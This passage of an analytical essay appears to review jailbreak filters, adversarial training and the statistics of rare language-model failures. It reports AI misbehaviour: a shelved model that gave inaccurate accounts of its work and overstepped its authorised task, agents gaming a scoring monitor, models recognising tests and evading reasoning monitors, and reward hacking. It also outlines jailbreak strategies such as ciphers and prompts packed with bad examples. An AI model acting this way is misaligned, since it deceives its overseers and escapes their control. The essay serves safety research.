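| System | Added computing cost, with the older filters as 100 | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
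| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models. It also says that refusals fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%; the new rate is 0.05%. Relative to the older filters in the same table, refusals fell by about a third.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models, although the researchers do not expect the choice of model to matter much.

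Some attacks that got past the filters made the chatbot less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker who defeats the filters may get worse advice than an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the loss varied so much between attacks that somebody could probably find one that reduces capability less.

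No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's result may therefore be partly due to who tested it.

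## Language models trained against failures found one at a time

A developer can check answers against a banned word or a written list of forbidden topics. Most repairs to language models start with less, often just a few examples of a model lying, flattering its user or obeying an instruction hidden in an email. We learn little from a study of repairs to such open-ended failures unless it also tests the model on failures that the training left out. The studies so far report large reductions in the failures that researchers targeted and more uneven reductions in related ones, but some failures remained in every study.

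### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a text filter that would almost never fail. Redwood had one language model continue pieces of fan fiction by a sentence, and trained a second model to block any sentence that introduced an injury. It can be hard to tell whether a sentence does so. For example, a sentence in which a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her counts, because it implies that he has died.

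The researchers attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased handwritten attacks to make 12,514 more, and contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Labellers found an injury in only about a third of these, so the filter trained on roughly 6,400 genuine failures, while an image classifier can train on five million attacks.

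On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The final test had 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The filter missed two of these before the three rounds of training and two afterwards. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. The filter missed so few injuries partly because it was very cautious, and it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

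Contractors took longer to find failures in the final filter than in the original. The average time rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. The remaining failures also tended to be milder, with injuries more often implied than stated. But when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, they used tricks the contractors had not thought of and found some failures with direct injuries.

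One result supports patching. Most attacks that beat the final filter also beat the earlier versions, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones and not side effects of the repairs. But patching removed failures slowly, and an attacker who needs 26 minutes instead of 13 will still succeed.

### Repairing a filter from one example

Two years later, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers focus on repairing a filter quickly instead of aiming for one that never fails. They cite the limited progress on image robustness as one reason. In their scheme, a developer watches for successful jailbreaks, and a language model turns each one into many imitations that ask for other harmful things. The developer then trains the filter on these imitations and on harmless requests.

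The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies. One hides the request in a cipher, and another fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot misbehaving. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy and generated about 1,000 imitations of it. Averaged over three chatbots, the best of the five methods they compared cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the same filter on only the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set.

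The variants closely resembled the attacks in training. A filter trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code was tested on requests in Morse code, and one trained on prompts full of bad examples was tested on prompts with more of them. The study never withheld a whole strategy from training, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle a new one. Image researchers who changed the perturbation also found that protection extended to similar attacks and weakened as the attacks became less similar. Among the repair methods, one that wrote text-matching rules did nearly as well as the best on familiar attacks but considerably worse on variants.

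The increase in refusals was small, although Peng and colleagues point out that the filter was trained on harmless conversations from the same collection they used to measure the increase. They also say the approach is unsuitable when a single answer can cause great harm, because the developer has to notice a jailbreak before it does much damage. They add that an attacker who knows how the repairs work might design attacks that exploit them.

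### Ten failures and an automated repair loop

Both of these projects dealt with filters and people trying to beat them. Much misbehaviour happens without an attacker, and by 2026 researchers were using AI agents to train it out of the models themselves. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

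In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents ten failures to repair, one at a time. Each team had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitoring program read their code to enforce this.

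The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers. If a model scores s₀ on a test before training and s₁ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed is

$$c = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had between three and five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares,

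$$G = \left(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k\right)^{1/k}.$$

This average penalizes methods that do poorly on any one test. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that leaves even one test no better than before scores zero.

The table gives the best result for each failure and describes the additional test that the researchers kept hidden from the agents.

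| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
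| Privacy violations | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries against a text |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who persist in a false belief |

All ten failures became less common, and the best method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These are strong results for patching, but the conditions were favorable because the target models had only 2 to 7 billion weights and the researchers deliberately picked a model with plenty of room to improve for each failure.

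The repairs were also cheap to find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid 28 people with AI safety experience $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human proposal for each of the seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

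A second monitor also found agents exploiting the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results.

### How far the repairs carried over

Chen and colleagues also tested the repaired models with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1. The same method closed 82% of the gap on the tests the agents had used for tuning.

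More tuning did not always help. When the researchers audited four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, the one near the middle scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. Later gains on the tuning tests may therefore have been partly specific to those tests. The researchers consider this an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

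The researchers have firmer evidence that the choice of tests matters. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single test instead of the full set. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test and 2.0% on another, but made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams of agents, each tuning against a different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero.

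This is the closest the language-model work comes to directly testing the patching of one failure at a time, and the result is discouraging. A repair aimed at a single example of a problem mostly fixed only that example. Repairs aimed at several different examples at once also worked on new ones, much as varied training images protected classifiers better than a second norm did.

The agents automated the search for repairs, but people had chosen the ten failures and written the tests beforehand, and the tests stayed the same throughout. The PGD loop, by contrast, looks for new failures after every repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, which leaves an agent with no test result to improve.

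### Damage to behaviour that nobody was repairing

In the ten main experiments, the researchers checked only whether a repair harmed general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, not whether it made another failure worse. They rejected a method if it caused a statistically clear drop in any of the three, but because the samples were small, a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell after all ten repairs, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases, so "preserving capability" is a generous description.

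Two longer experiments looked for side effects among failures directly. For a week, 12 agents worked on a model with 32 billion weights and another 12 on one with 72 billion, and Petri scored every attempt on ten kinds of failure at once. The list differed from the one in the main experiments and included self-harm, child safety and help with harmful projects. If I is the set of failures that improved and cᵢ the share of the gap closed on failure i, the score was

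$$\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i\in I} c_i\right)^{1/|I|}.$$

A method that closed half the gap on one failure and did nothing for the others would score only 5%.

Many attempted repairs improved all ten failures rather than reducing some and worsening others. This happened in 141 of 227 attempts on the larger model and 116 of 340 on the smaller one. Willingness to help with harmful projects got worse most often, in 135 attempts on the smaller model, but a check for significant worsening in any of the ten failures rejected only two attempts across both experiments. The score covered only these ten, so other failures could have grown worse without affecting it.

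Safety did trade off against usefulness. On the smaller model, the best acceptable attempt scored 21.6%. Another reached 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 attempts they rejected on that model, 69 had this problem. Image researchers face a similar choice when adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Many failures remained after a week of searching. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. On the larger model, the best attempt came 80 hours before the end, and none of the agents' next 112 submissions beat it. The researchers caution that the stopping point is not a proven limit.

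Anthropic also tried the method on a model close to commercial quality. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap with some 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which tuned its data against the same kind of audit that produced the scores. Anthropic says nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

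### Training that hides a failure

A model may also do well on a test because it has learned when to hide unwanted behaviour. Researchers found in 2024 that adversarial training can teach this to a language model with a planted trigger for such behaviour, instead of removing the behaviour.

A language model reads text that may reveal whether it is being tested or used for real. If its behaviour depends on that difference, a tester can try a great many prompts and see only good answers, because every prompt looks like a test. Image training has no counterpart to this problem, since a classifier has no representation of being tested that could affect its answer. The nearest equivalent is a flattened gradient, which a gradient-free search gets around.

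Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their joint experiments by rejecting any version that showed more signs of recognising a test than the original model did. This check is useful but covers only the signs that a judge can see. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra, in a safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. Both findings make a clean test result less reassuring, though neither shows that safety training taught the model to conceal anything, since a more capable model may recognise tests anyway.

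### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the task a user had authorised. It credited changes throughout training, from the choice of text to the grading of answers. It also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

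In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous one in internal tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

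Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. This suggests that the two repairs conflict, because training a model to persist also makes it more likely to overstep. But OpenAI had not established the cause and said it would investigate.

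The decision is good evidence that serious failures can remain, or return, after a leading developer's alignment training. It is weaker evidence about patching itself, because OpenAI has not said which repairs it attempted on this model or for how long. The tests also found the problem before the public had the model.

Results for later releases are mixed. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to admit what it could not do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted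 what the models refuse. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The greater awareness of evaluation somewhat supports this argument, though it doesn't show how much the scores overstate alignment.

Pre-release tests do not always reveal problems. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It also found that one contributing fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models, and it suspects updated training was the reason. It has since added tests for the behaviours behind the incidents. One is a hacking exercise with a deliberate setup mistake that makes it impossible to solve without leaving the permitted systems.

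## Counting failures by worst case or by frequency

A model can pass every test before release and still fail afterwards because people use it far more often than anyone tested it. How much such a rare failure matters depends on the standard. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single allowed change fools the network, whereas people usually judge a chatbot by how often it fails. People who disagree about patching often assume different standards.

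### The same classifiers under noise and under attack

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, scored CIFAR-10 classifiers by frequency and by worst case. They made 100 random changes to each test image within the usual limit of 8/255 and averaged the accuracy, then attacked each image with PGD within the same limit. They also counted the images that a classifier labelled correctly under at least 99% of the random changes. The table gives the results in per cent.

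| Training | Unaltered images | Random changes | Right under at least 99% of random changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD attacks | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The ordinary network correctly classifies more than nine in ten images with random changes, yet an attacker can fool it on almost every image. Its accuracy under random changes is seven points higher than the PGD-trained network's. Random changes lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 0.23 points, so by this measure its training has nearly solved the problem. Comparing the 26% failure rate of the best CIFAR-10 network with the share of chatbot conversations that go wrong means comparing a worst case with a frequency.

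The third network comes from a method that aims for probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier f to be right under most random changes instead of all of them. With a tolerance of ρ, an image counts as a success if

$$\Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right] \ge 1-\rho.$$

The method trains on the average loss over the worst few random changes and never searches for the single worst one. It has the best scores in both noise columns and almost no resistance to PGD. These results are compatible because, as Fort noted, failures can be rare yet extremely numerous.

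Adversarial training may be the better choice even for random changes. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. The specialised methods kept higher clean accuracy but were less robust in the worst case. This seems to contradict the table, and the definition of probabilistic robustness may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues describe it both as the chance of a correct answer and as the chance of an unchanged one. PGD training looks much better on the second measure, because most of the network's errors occur even without noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a milder trade-off for a method that combines the two aims, with better results under random changes and slightly worse ones under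 attack.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) defend the frequency standard with the example of a network that identifies objects in a self-driving car's path. Nobody is likely to train a perfect network, so the manufacturer needs to know how often its network fails. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk.

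They also found a way to estimate very small probabilities of error. Their program draws random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to causing an error, makes new variations of those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach errors, the probability of an error is about one in a million. They tested it on a small collision-detection network with 172 safety properties, each known to be violated by at least one input. The program found violations of all 172, while ten billion random samples missed eight.

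But Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be the wrong one when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". Someone searching for an error needs to find only one, however rare it is.

### Three calculations

A failure rate of one in a million produces about a thousand failures over a billion uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same calculation and adds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

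An attacker who makes k independent tries, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one try in 100 works, 100 tries give a 63% chance of success and 300 tries give 95%.

If a system's failure rate is p, testers will see no failures in n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For example, ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

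| Failure rate | Failures in a billion uses | Tries for an even chance of success | Clean tests needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 69 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 690,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 69 million | 300 million |

The expected number of failures is correct even if failures come in clusters, but the other two columns are correct only if failures are independent. An average rate of 1% might mean that every prompt fails once in 100 attempts, or that one prompt in 100 fails every time. Repeating a single prompt will eventually produce a failure in the first case, but usually won't in the second.

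Angell and colleagues found that repeating a harmful request often produces a harmful answer. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 random answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo.

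Some of that rise may come from errors by the program that graded the answers. When failures are this rare, the grader's error rate matters as much as the model's. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They adjust the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, draw k answers from it, and correct for the difference. If p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

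$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also showed that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise reports rates that vary widely with the model and the choice of prompts. A rate such as "one in a million" therefore means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

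### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Developers can rarely run as many tests as a model will have users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe in an ordinary test, but it is closer to failing than one that fails once in a billion, and elicitation probability measures that difference.

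The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the method assumes that, for large n,

$$-\log Q(n) \propto n^{-c}$$

for some constant c, which it estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

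Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the method extrapolates that it will halve again with each further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10^−2, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^−1. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably find no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one on which the model fails at least a tenth of the time.

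The forecast can also give the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer. The attacker's formula then becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where each prompt has its own probability pᵢ. This total can be high even if no single prompt is likely to fail.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some as small as 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

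The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter.

The main test also replaced harmful advice with something easier to measure, the probability of one particular sentence of instructions. Angell and colleagues criticise relying on hand-crafted stand-ins like this. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

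They also applied the method to behaviour without an attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice likely, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

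All these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The attackers in the study did not change their prompts in response to the model, and no deployment was more than 1,000 times as large as its test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but point out that the alternative, searching for the worst prompt, may find one so rare that no user would ever send it, or miss a common failure by looking in the wrong place.

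Developers might also make a model's failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that this method predicts their failures more accurately. That would help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it would not necessarily make failures rarer.

### A theorem about prompts

Reducing a failure's frequency may do little to stop an attacker who can choose the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, claim that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. Their proof treats the model's text as a mixture of two sources,

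$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}.$$

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

Suppose an attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad source. Each sentence is more typical of P₋ than of P₊, so it shifts the model's next sentence towards P₋. The odds in favour of the bad source typically grow by a factor of at least e^β per sentence, where β measures how much the two sources differ. If the bad source's average score never exceeds a negative number γ, then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

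$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

For α = 10^−9, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about five sentences. If further training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, ordinary users would see far fewer failures, but the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several common protections. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt by an amount proportional to the instruction's length. Picking the best of n answers adds only log n / β sentences to the prompt. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to overcome the model's polite refusals.

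Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, used it to write prompts, and gave those prompts to the original. The original became disagreeable after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They estimate β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30 for the behaviours they studied. A model without alignment training had a β about a fifth as large, which suggests that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt, though they leave this as a conjecture.

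The theorem assumes that the bad source stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A non-zero probability of harm is not enough. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence at random once in a million sentences, no prompt can make harm more likely. The assumptions are more plausible for real models, which respond to their prompts. But nobody can extract a true bad source from a model, so the experiment used a specially trained copy.

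The prompts may also be less useful to an attacker than the theorem implies. A disagreeable prompt that gets a disagreeable reply is a weak failure. A prompt that draws out dangerous instructions by imitating the bad source might have to contain much of the information the attacker wants. Wolf and colleagues also score only the next sentence and acknowledge that rating real behaviour is more complicated.

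The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues reply that their stand-in produced working prompts easily, although training one takes access to a similar model. They accept that a limit on prompt length could in principle protect a model, but a limit of five sentences would make a chatbot nearly useless. A more practical way around the theorem is a separate filter that can block every answer, as in the experiment with the word "purple", because the theorem covers choosing the best of several answers but not withholding all of them.

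### Which failures can tolerate a rate

Ordinary mistakes can be counted by frequency, so patching can succeed by making them rarer without eliminating them. If a chatbot sometimes invents a reference, the total harm is roughly the number of invented references times the harm each one does, so halving the rate halves the harm. The worst-case standard would not reflect that improvement, because a model that invents a reference in every second conversation and one that does so once in a million conversations both fail it.

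This reasoning doesn't hold when a single failure could do irreversible harm. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, the failure rate has to be below one in 100 billion. Demonstrating that by direct testing would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. Webb's and Angell's shortcuts need far fewer samples, but their estimates apply only to the kinds of input the testers chose. A developer then needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's failure rate, such as a limit on what the model can do.

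The worst-case standard is also appropriate when an attacker is persistent, even if each failure does only moderate harm. Redwood Research's injury filter almost never missed an injury in random continuations, but contractors with a search tool took less than half an hour on average to find an injury it missed. An attacker can also publish a working prompt, and other people can then cause a one-in-a-million failure as often as they like.

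A literal worst-case standard, though, is of little use for comparing chatbots, because nearly all of them would fail if prompts were unlimited. The image benchmark avoids this problem by limiting how much an image can be changed. For chatbots, the natural limit is the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, hours or computation. Doubling the time needed to find a jailbreak may stop a bored teenager, but not somebody determined to build a weapon.

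A model that searches for loopholes in a scoring program acts as a persistent attacker, even if nobody intended it to. If the program wrongly approves one answer in a million, that error is harmless as long as answers arrive at random. But training rewards the wrongly approved answers, so most of the model's output may come to exploit the loophole. In that case, testers can't use the error rate they measured before training to predict the rate afterwards.
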